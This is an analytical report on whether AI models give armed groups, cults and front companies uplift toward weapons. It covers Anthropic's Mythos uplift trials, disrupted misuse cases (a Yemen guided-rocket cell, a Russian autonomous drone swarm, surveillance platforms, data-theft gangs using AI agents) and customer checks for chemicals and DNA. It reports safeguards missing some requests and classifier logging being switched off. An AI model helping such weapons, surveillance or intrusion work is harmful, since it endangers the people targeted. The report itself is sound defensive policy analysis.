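In November, the company tested Mythos 5.2 with two new scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The highest-rated report came from a team with a bacteriophage expert, and no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

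The graders in June estimated 72.5 days for a weaker model, so these figures cannot form a single trend. They depend heavily on the task and on what the graders imagine people would do without AI. The rise from 8.4 to 15 days is better evidence of progress, if the tasks and graders stayed the same. The feasibility scores were low, so a team can save weeks of work and still produce a plan that experts don't think would succeed.

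### Criticism of the decisions

Mowshowitz, who writes commentaries on new AI models, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but objected that Anthropic had never said what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and the company decides whether the difference is enough. He doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump, for instance if someone found a way around the models' known weaknesses.

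Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision also accepted the verdict on the public evidence, but thought it depended too much on the opinions of a few people. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. The chemistry ratings are especially relevant to the middle tier, because cults and armed groups have got further with chemical weapons than with biological ones. When one of three experts calls the model useless and the other two compare it to a specialist, the panel is too small to show whether the dissenter had bad luck with the model, had higher standards or was right.

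The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not got the model's best performance in one of its automated tests, which involved analysing and designing biological sequences. Fifty-seven people with relevant skills had taken the test, each spending no more than two or three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 got a similar amount of time and a fixed amount of computing. The reviewers estimated that the human participants' resources cost two to ten times as much as the model's.

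Anthropic's results support this concern. In another version of the test, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, twice the computing allowance and eight earlier attempts to learn from, and the model improved on every measure. A group with money would not stop after two hours. But this test was only one part of the evidence, and a higher score would not have removed the errors of judgement that decided the verdict.

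The reviewers' last complaint was that no independent party had checked the conclusion. Anthropic brought in outside testers for other risks, including whether its models could automate AI research, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk from Mythos 5.1. Frontier Design Group ran the crop-disease exercise, but that is different from judging the evidence as a whole. An independent assessor with access to the confidential results could publish a conclusion without the details.

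Government testing did not fill this gap in June. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, but the results Anthropic published from that work cover cyberattacks, safeguards and the model's behaviour, not chemistry or biology. Comparing developers is also difficult because they measure uplift against different baselines.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

All the human exercises with the Mythos models ended in written plans. In the best-known test of practical work, a randomized trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. The result was less worrying, because help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed the set.

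Anthropic had earlier run a much smaller laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. There was no uplift in that test either, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company inferred that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. That may be true for basic procedures, but a test of eight people on simple tasks provides little evidence about difficult ones. A test also can't show much uplift if nearly everyone succeeds without AI.

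The contrast between the laboratory trial and the planning trials has at least three possible explanations. The models may have improved, since Hong and colleagues tested systems about a year older than Mythos 5. The participants also differed, and PhD chemists can recognise and use advice that a novice cannot. Finally, the tasks differed. Writing a plan depends mostly on information, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. No published trial has changed only one of these three factors, so their effects cannot yet be separated.

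The models have improved. On a test of virology questions, many with laboratory images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Anthropic's overall judgement moved in the same direction between February and June. The laboratory trial is therefore out of date as a measure of how much current models can help a novice, but it is still good evidence that a model can answer questions well without making a novice competent in the laboratory.

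The middle tier still lacks a hands-on test with people who have practical experience. An industrial technician might turn good advice into good work much faster than a novice, or might find the model's advice too general to help. The laboratory trial did not include such people, and the planning exercises did not let them use any equipment.

### Whether skilled users gain more

In the June chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model performed at a level "commensurate with the user's scientific expertise". Users who knew more, and who were better at drawing out the model's abilities, got more from it. In the September results, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans, which may explain the difference.

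This supports the claim that using AI well takes expertise, which makes the middle tier more worrying relative to novices. It does not show that states gain less than the middle tier. If help simply rises with the user's expertise, a state's weapons scientists should gain the most. The crop-disease exercises suggest the opposite, since specialists had little or no lead over generalists who used the same model. Both findings would fit the pattern that the argument about the middle tier depends on, in which users need solid scientific training to benefit from the model but gain less from it once they know the particular problem deeply.

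It is only a guess for now. The finding about expertise comes from testers' experience with the model, and Anthropic did not randomly assign people with different levels of training to work with or without it. Experts may also have rated the model more highly because they asked it harder questions. The internet-only comparison showed that chemists without weapons expertise benefited too.

None of these exercises tested whether money and facilities matter. No participant had a factory, a budget or a staff, so the results would have been the same for a biologist working for a rich cult and one working alone in a flat. Even a very large effect in such a trial would show only that AI helps trained people write plans, not that an organisation can turn better plans into a much better chance of success.

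### What a test of a middle-tier team would need

A better test would use realistic teams. A cult, militia or front company could plausibly recruit industrial chemists, process engineers, technicians and recent graduates, perhaps under a manager who doesn't understand the science. The manager matters because Aum's leaders chose the wrong specialist and often misread their own results. Each team should also have a budget for equipment, software and outside help, since deciding what to buy is part of the work. The team could use that budget to hire an AI specialist, rather than being given one.

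The comparison group should have the same budget as the group using AI and be allowed to hire consultants. An internet-only group is a reasonable comparison when modeling a student, but not a company. Suppose teams score 30 on average with only the internet, 55 with hired consultants and 60 with an AI model. The model adds 30 points compared with the internet, but only 5 compared with what a rich group could do anyway. If consultants raised the score only to 35, the model would add 25 points, and the objection that rich groups can hire experts would be much weaker.

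Consultants would be easier to recruit for a harmless project than for a weapon, because nobody would refuse or call the police. Testers could allow for this by limiting which specialists a team can approach, making some unavailable, or imposing a large penalty for each approach. They could then report how much the model's advantage depends on how hard experts are to hire. A fourth group with both consultants and AI would show whether the two replace or reinforce each other.

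The test work should last weeks or months. Sixteen hours is long enough to draft a plan but too short to discover that it was wrong, buy something different and try again. Longer trials would give a model more chances to help with troubleshooting. They would also expose weaknesses that matter more over time, such as losing track of constraints and underestimating how errors accumulate. A short exercise could therefore overstate or understate uplift.

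Testers can use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, as in the crop-disease exercise, so that nobody needs to handle a dangerous substance or learn anything about a weapon. The tasks should have the same general difficulties as a weapons project, such as incomplete instructions, unreliable early results and the move from a small batch to steady production. Testers should measure whether quality holds up as production grows, because the historical cases suggest that a programme can fail even after a promising laboratory result.

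They should also count errors, for example by inserting known mistakes into some of the model's advice and recording how many each team catches, how long that takes and how far the missed ones would have set the project back. This would test Anthropic's main reason for its verdicts. A group would have less need of a leading specialist if ordinary engineers caught most of the errors, but if they missed most of them, the model might only lead them to fail sooner.

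Finally, evaluators should report results separately for novices, funded teams with general training, and specialists, as Chan and colleagues have proposed for different kinds of user, because a single average would hide the differences between these groups. They should also report each group's success rates with and without AI, not only the ratio between the two.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose that 20% of funded teams succeed at a harmless task without AI, and testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They would need about 39 teams in each of two groups. With three people per team at $150 an hour each, an eight-week full-time trial would cost about $11 million in labour alone, compared with about $560,000 for a 16-hour exercise of the same size. If testers graded work on a scale instead of as success or failure, and AI raised the average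 score by one standard deviation, about 17 teams per group would be enough.

A developer might also replace a model before a slow trial of it is finished. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months. Testers could still reuse the results from the groups without AI as a baseline for later models, as long as the task stays secret and other tools don't change much. Developers could run the full trial once a year and use quicker tests in between to look for large changes.

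Trials that use harmless stand-in tasks can misjudge the danger. They might overstate it if the model is much better at common, well-documented industrial processes than at making a weapon that few people have ever made. They could understate it if the stand-in task needs more physical skill than the real one. Specialists who know the dangerous work could compare the difficulty of the two tasks confidentially, but their judgement would be hard for outsiders to check.

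The more serious objection to publishing the results is that a detailed report on where a funded team got stuck, and which of its problems a model solved, would help people trying to build a weapon. Anthropic already redacts part of its published risk assessment. But if a developer withholds everything, outsiders can't tell whether it ruled out dangerous uplift carefully or because that answer was convenient. It could publish the kinds of team, their budgets, the comparison groups and the overall scores, and give the details to government evaluators and an independent reviewer. Agreeing with them in advance on what result would cross the threshold would answer Mowshowitz's complaint without revealing how to make a weapon.

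## What militias, contractors and criminal groups have done with AI

Uplift trials rely on recruited participants, so they can't show what a militia or gang does with an AI model, its own equipment and its own aims. AI developers can see some of this on their platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The more capable Fable and Mythos models came up in only one case, in which someone was illicitly using a model's answers to train another model.

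Six of the cases concern conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, the users were designing weapons or the systems that aim them. They already had the hardware and knew how to use it, and they wanted Claude to help with software. This roughly fits the argument about the middle tier, since the groups had the physical means and AI supplied part of the expertise. But the investigators had no comparison group, so any claim about uplift in these cases is an estimate.

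### The weapons cell in northern Yemen

The Yemen cell was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that was meant to include a hypersonic glider. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, in place of the human engineers who would have written the guidance, navigation and control software, which steers a vehicle in flight and keeps it stable. The users ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the first one's work.

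The cell evidently had rocket hardware, somewhere to launch it and people who understood it. Anthropic does not give the cell's staff numbers or budget, or establish whether it had any software engineers. Claude may have made the project possible if the cell had none, or may only have saved time if it had a few.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and the test is the only launch it reports from the three programmes.

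It is hard to judge from one failed launch how much Claude had helped. The fault could have been in the software, the hardware or the way the cell combined them, and well-funded missile programmes also lose early test vehicles. The cell's quick return to Claude is more informative, because it shows that the cell could get a second opinion within hours, which Aum Shinrikyo never could. It is not known whether Claude's explanation was right or whether the cell acted on it.

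Anthropic saw only the cell's use of Claude and acknowledges that it had limited visibility into the wider programme. Conversations about software would not necessarily show who built the rocket, who paid for it or who gave the orders. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built simulation tools that it could keep running offline without Claude.

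Whether the cell was a nonstate group depends on whom it worked for, and Anthropic did not name an organisation. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI* (El Deeb, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control northern Yemen. Naharnet's headline, *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026), calls the users fighters, which Anthropic did not establish. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told the Associated Press it was "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources for weapons, and said it had its own modern production technology. He had reason to deny the story, and even if he was telling the truth about the leadership, engineers in Houthi territory could have been working on their own initiative.

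If the cell belonged to the Houthis, it is a borderline member of the middle tier, because the movement governs territory and gets weapons from a state. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), foreign warships intercepted sixteen vessels between September 2015 and January 2023 carrying about 29,000 small arms and light weapons, among other arms, despite a United Nations embargo. A cell that needed an AI model to write guidance software was presumably not getting that software from Iran, so it seems fairly independent in this part of the work. But Iranian engineers could still have supplied the rocket or advised on it.

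AI supplied the cell with software engineering, a common skill in most of the world, like the machining the Islamic State used to make munitions. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can provide common skills where they are scarce. It is much weaker evidence that AI can replace someone who has built missiles before, who may be the person the cell needed most after its launch failed.

### Russian freelancers and a procurement manager

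The Russian drone team set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and attack them without a human giving the order. The team used Claude to build the core software, from coordination between drones to the final approach. During these sessions, the team connected real components and loaded code onto them, so the project had gone beyond simulation, but Anthropic does not report any flights or strikes.

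Anthropic judges that this was a small, specialised group of freelancers who took both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. It linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance jobs. The members had ties to a regional university. They said the defence ministry and two Russian technology funding bodies had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this claim. They trained their image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as their demonstration target.

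The team was probably nonstate in that it was not part of the government, but the likely user of its drones was an army at war. If its claims about funding were true, it was closer to a defence contractor. It also shows little sign of the industrial capacity that defines the middle tier. AI mainly widened the range of work the team could take on. A drone swarm needs several kinds of software specialist, and Claude let a few freelancers attempt all of that work. They would still have needed a manufacturer to turn a working prototype into a weapon an army could use in quantity, although Russia has many such manufacturers.

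In the other Russian case, which involved no weapons design, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The orders included German-made sensors, solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrew. The user had also secured a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

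The manager used Claude to help find suppliers and intermediaries, draft emails in English, Chinese and Russian, write tender specifications, and compare prices for about 40 items per tender. Anthropic notes that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane. Many legitimate companies ask for quotations in Chinese every day. The purpose was much clearer in other documents the manager wrote with Claude, including briefings to the bureau's director in which he or she openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

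Siemens and Toshiba had no such documents when they supplied Imhausen's project in the 1980s. Each saw its own order and a believable explanation. An AI developer may see the order, the explanation and the real purpose in a single account if the user is careless enough to put all three there. A more careful buyer could use an AI model for the quotations and write the briefings without it.

Anthropic does not say whether the bureau is private or state-owned. Given its probable customers, the bureau belongs with companies that supply governments rather than with armed groups acting for themselves. The manager lacked office labour and language skills, and nothing in the account suggests a need for help with weapons expertise. The case still matters for the middle tier because a front company buying for a cult or a militia would produce much the same paperwork. Aum ran its own purchasing companies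 and needed staff who could keep quiet, but a group that can hand most of the correspondence to a model needs fewer such staff.

### Surveillance companies and consultants

Commercial spyware vendors sell governments and other customers tools for secretly monitoring people. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform to monitor social media in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform sorted people by location, demographic group and political leaning, and produced briefings in formal Arabic. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, or to someone acting for it. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets.

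This case has stronger outside evidence than most. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T surveillance product, based on a company brochure that reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. The product closely resembled what Anthropic saw three years later. The resemblance makes the attribution more believable, though it does not prove who held the account.

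S2T is a private company and therefore a nonstate actor, although the official style of the briefings suggests that it was working for governments. AI did the work of multilingual analysts and writers. The company presumably already knew the surveillance business and could have hired such people, so AI probably helped mainly by making the work cheaper and faster.

A case in Mali shows a larger change in what one contractor can do. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a national interception platform that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the part that writes intelligence dossiers on individual phone numbers does not check for a warrant. The consultant was working for Mali's intelligence service but, as far as Anthropic could tell, was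 not a state employee. AI made up for the consultant's lack of an engineering team, but only the state could provide access to the networks. As in Yemen, the ban came too late to undo the work, because the platform runs on local computers with its own AI model.

Contractors are often hard to distinguish from the agencies that hire them. Anthropic had only low confidence that a contractor, rather than Chinese state security, ran an operation to recruit Uyghurs in Syria as informants. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Claude declined several of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

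The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, is more clearly a nonstate actor. Anthropic linked it to an influence campaign in which at least four participants worked for media outlets belonging to its political front. The campaign had managers, a committee that approved content and a shared system of AI agents. Participants used Claude to write propaganda and to build profiles of people inside Iran from about 52,000 archived messages. Like the surveillance companies, the organisation had money and staff, and used AI to do more of what it already did.

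### A comparison with cybercrime

Criminal hackers have gone further with AI than any of these weapons developers. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At another company, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The hackers often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

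The affiliates are nonstate actors who want money. They used AI for labour and for knowledge of unfamiliar systems, and they could act on that knowledge from their computers, whereas the Yemen cell had to put its software into a rocket and launch it.

To find what separates the most dangerous users from the rest, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

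Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the other parts of the score was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in them. The number of attack techniques a user employed was an equally weak predictor. The highest-scoring user, who was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. That campaign stood out because its operators had built a system in which AI agents carried out successive stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues conclude that this kind of orchestration now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones better than skill does.

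The evidence that skill matters less is stronger than the evidence that orchestration has taken its place. Guru and colleagues used a standard catalogue of attack techniques that has no entry for orchestration, so they could not count it across all 832 accounts. Their main example is a suspected state-sponsored campaign rather than a criminal gang's. The model's contribution is also part of the risk score, so a user who hands a whole operation to AI agents will tend to score higher by definition.

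Outside researchers had already questioned the original account of that campaign, according to *security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. They doubted that agents could carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". The doubt about agents' abilities is now out of date, but Beaumont's point still has some force because the hackers used common tools that defenders know well. Even so, a gang can do a great deal of damage by running familiar attacks much faster.

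*The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the annual cybercrime report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, lists AI, encryption and proxies among the factors expanding cybercrime. In 2025 the agency had warned that gangs were using AI to write scams in many languages and to impersonate people, according to MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*. This kind of fraud is little help in predicting whether a drug cartel would use a model to develop a weapon.

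### Tests of targeting and weapons software

Anthropic published its own tests of these abilities alongside the misuse cases. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) covers finding people from scraps of information and writing software for simulated drones.

The models were best at finding people. The strongest one located outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for champion players of GeoGuessr, an online geography game, on a similar task with different pictures. In another test, a model took about 11 minutes to assess a collection of invented social media posts that a human analyst would have needed two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic argues that the high cost of analysts' time has often protected people from this kind of search, and that AI weakens that protection.

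Drone software was harder. The stronger models wrote working code for the simpler tasks, weaker models mostly failed, and no model reliably handled the hardest conditions. In a test of steering a drone to a vehicle, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 20% of attempts across all conditions. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, succeeded in 1.6%. Kimi did much better on some of the easier tasks, and Anthropic expects open models to catch up, which would let a group continue this work after a ban.

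The simulations were simpler than a battlefield, which may have inflated the models' scores. But the models also worked alone, without the internet or an engineer to spot their mistakes, so Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum. The company did not measure uplift directly. It cites its misuse cases as evidence that people are already using models for this work "successfully". That is a fair description of writing software, but a generous one given that the Yemen cell's one reported launch seems to have failed.

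Anthropic expects AI to most help groups with few resources, which gain new expertise, and states that are short of analysts and engineers. It adds that a lack of materials will still hold many of them back. Groups like the Yemen cell fall between the two. They have already solved some of the material problems but have far fewer engineers than a state, so the tests give more reason to worry about them than Anthropic's summary suggests.

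### How much company reports reveal

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical of misuse. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how many militias or front companies use AI, or whether the number is growing. The 832 accounts are also a selected sample, because Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify.

A developer can also report only what it detects. In the contractor programme where Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, according to The Next Web. Finding those conversations later, among about 133 million exchanges, required going back to the raw transcripts. Groups that run an open-weight model on their own computers do not appear in any company's records.

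The weapons cases all involve conventional weapons, which could be misleading about chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's report sorts misuse into seven areas, including biological misuse, but has no separate heading for chemical weapons. Its biological cases mostly involve state-linked research, some of it by users who reached Claude through resellers, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. None involves a cult, a cartel or a militia. This may be because very few such groups want these weapons, as the historical record suggests, or because classifiers block the more obvious biological requests before a project can develop. Capable groups may also be better at hiding, since Anthropic argues that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. The reports don't contain enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

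Anthropic also has a stake in how readers interpret its findings, because dramatic cases support policies it favours, such as limits on China's access to advanced chips, and make its monitoring look valuable. The company does admit that its safeguards missed some of the Yemen cell's requests and that the ban left the offline tools in place. These embarrassing admissions make its account more believable, but outsiders cannot check it without seeing the conversations.

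Conflict Armament Research reconstructed the Islamic State's arms production from workshops and munitions in Mosul, after the weapons had been made. Anthropic saw part of the Yemen cell's work while it was under way but never saw the rocket. If investigators recovered a guided rocket from northern Yemen, they could compare its software with the code in Anthropic's records. A match would establish that the cell's work had ended up in a real weapon, and the rocket's other parts might show whether the cell had built it alone or with a state's help.

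## Customer checks on chemicals, DNA and equipment

Claude could write guidance software for the Yemen cell, but the cell had to get its rocket elsewhere. Most groups that want a weapon must buy materials and machines, and each purchase is a chance to stop them. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks work best against buyers who look out of place. Middle-tier groups are harder to catch because their front companies can also be real businesses.

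### How a check works

A full check has six steps, though few sellers take all of them for every order.

| Step | What the seller does | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirms that the buyer exists and is not on a sanctions list | False names, sanctioned people and firms |
| Ownership and control | Finds out who owns the buyer and who directs it | A hidden owner behind a respectable name |
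| Stated end use | Asks what the goods are for and where they will stay | Buyers with no believable purpose |
| Fit | Compares the order with the buyer's trade, size and staff | Goods or amounts that make no sense for that business |
| Monitoring | Compares new orders with earlier ones | A business that changes direction without explanation |
| Reporting | Tells the authorities about suspicious orders | A buyer who tries several sellers |

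Lone buyers tend to fail customer checks early, because someone with no company, laboratory or trade has trouble explaining why they need an industrial chemical, and many suppliers refuse to sell to private individuals.

An established company passes most of the steps because most of its answers are true. It has premises and a history of paid invoices, and its staff can discuss the goods. The ownership, fit and monitoring steps are the most likely to expose it, but they take the most work. When Iraq secretly bought half of H+H Metalform, only a check on its owners could have revealed the change. Judging fit requires someone who knows the customer's trade, and the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum seems to have had no such person.

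Reporting matters because an authority that hears from several suppliers can piece together a project even when each supplier saw only one part of it. This works only if at least some of them noticed something odd.

Malicious buyers are so rare that even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten out of a million customers are planning a weapon, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag about 10,000 honest customers and nine dangerous ones. For DNA orders, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of £73 to check the customer behind a flagged order. At that price, sellers would spend about £81,000 for each dangerous buyer they caught. If the ten were well-run companies and the check caught only two, the cost would be about £365,000 each. That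 could still be worth paying to prevent a mass-casualty attack, but a seller who bears the cost alone has little reason to pay it.

### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 countries have joined, bans toxic chemicals unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the amounts fit that purpose. Because the ban depends on intent, it applies even to chemicals that are not on any list. Member states must make violations a crime for people and companies, so the ban also covers nonstate groups such as cults.

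Under the convention, companies that handle more than set amounts of certain listed chemicals must also declare them to their government. The government passes the information to the OPCW, whose inspectors can visit the sites. These declarations give officials information in advance, while the general ban is broader but helps police only once they learn what somebody intends. However, some industrial chemicals that armed groups have turned into weapons are too common to list, so the declarations don't cover them.

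Export controls add a check at the border. The Australia Group, an informal forum that began in 1985 after Iraq used imported materials to make chemical weapons, keeps common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) reports that 42 countries and the European Union follow these lists. Each government issues its own licences and can ask about the buyer and the end use before goods leave. The system suits its original purpose of stopping hostile states from importing what they need, but it does much less to stop a group operating in an industrial country, where domestic sales need no export licence.

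Drug-precursor rules come closer to a full KYC system. A 1988 United Nations treaty requires governments to monitor trade in the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. In the EU, sellers of the most sensitive of these chemicals need a licence and must report suspicious orders, and their customers must declare how they will use the chemicals. Governments also notify one another about shipments before they leave.

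Despite these rules, the Mexican cartels get their ingredients in bulk. The best measurement of enforcement's effects comes from the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia, who studied a 1995 US operation against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other measures were close to their old levels within eighteen. Action against suppliers can therefore hurt industrial producers badly until they find replacements. A weapons project might be easier to stop than the drug trade, because it has no established market of crooked suppliers. But it might also be harder to stop, because it may need only a few deliveries, while a drug producer needs them constantly.

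Prosecutions depend heavily on undercover work. In January 2025 a federal jury in New York convicted two employees of Hubei Amarvel Biotech, a Chinese chemical company, of conspiring to import fentanyl ingredients, after a sting in which informants posed as customers. US Customs also caught Alcolac with a sting. KYC rules are designed for sellers who would rather not supply a criminal, so undercover buyers and prosecutors are needed to deal with sellers who don't care.

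The United States has lost a major safeguard at the factories themselves. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2007, required sites with dangerous chemicals to report what they held, follow a security plan and accept inspections. In July 2023 Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension that the House had approved by 409 votes to 1, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July.

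Congress had not restored the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme by early 2026, and there is no sign that it has since. CISA, the agency that ran the programme, can no longer require companies to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, according to its notice *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. The agency still offers voluntary advice through ChemLock, which CISA's *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* describes as open to any facility with dangerous chemicals. Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026) quotes an administration proposal to cut $40 million and 178 full-time posts because the programme had ended, although the site did not expect Congress to pass that budget unchanged.

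The programme had also checked facility staff for terrorist ties. A group that cannot buy a chemical might try to get a member hired by a company that has it, and customer checks would not prevent that. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting instead, and ask Congress for new powers if it needed them. DHS did not agree, although CISA itself had called the lack of vetting a gap that posed significant risks. A voluntary scheme would help careful employers, but a company with a malicious owner would not join.

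### Synthetic DNA

Many companies make DNA to order for research laboratories. Unlike a drum of chemicals, a DNA order reveals something about its purpose, because the seller can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. A sequence that matches is called a sequence of concern and leads to closer checks on the customer. The Scientist's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence while preserving a dangerous function, which makes this comparison less reliable. If so, sellers will have to rely more on knowing who the customer is.

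Carter and colleagues compared four sets of rules from 2024: guidance from the US and UK governments, an industry protocol and an international standard. All four called for verifying every customer's identity and confirming that anyone who orders a sequence of concern is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it, but they left many practical questions open, such as which documents a newly founded company should provide. IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit involved in the comparison, drafted forms to settle some of these questions and found that customers often describe their purpose only as "research purposes". Sellers who tried the forms worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their legitimacy. Even a full description can be hard to judge, because an expert in one pathogen may know little about another.

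The new US policy makes some of this guidance a condition of federal research funding. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that in 2010 the United States became the first country to publish government guidance on screening, but sellers could ignore it. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from approved suppliers. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

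According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers seeking approval must send orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. Keeping records that long makes it possible to spot a buyer whose orders look odd only in hindsight. NIST will also run test attacks on suppliers and screening services. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a recipient can immediately lose its funding over a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

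These penalties don't affect most of the middle tier, because cults, cartels and privately funded companies don't depend on federal grants as universities do. They would face the new checks only if their suppliers chose to apply them to every customer. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes specialists who had further doubts. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work.

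Congress could extend the duty to all sellers. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. The House has its own bill. NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

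Britain relies on guidance for now. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets expectations for buyers and sellers. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the British guidance calls for sellers to verify identity for every order and ask customers for updated information every 18 months. Regular updates help against capable groups because a company can change hands after passing its first check. In August 2026 the government was considering a law that would require laboratories to establish that their customers are legitimate and to inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

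In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go further than the US policy. It did so partly because some member states had diverging rules on screening and others had none. The Act would make sellers verify that customers have a legitimate need for listed products and report suspicious transactions (Peresson and Stadler, 2026, *Closing the implementation gap*). These duties would apply regardless of who funds the buyer, so the proposal fits the middle tier better than the US policy does. It was still a draft in July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

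### How DNA sellers have performed

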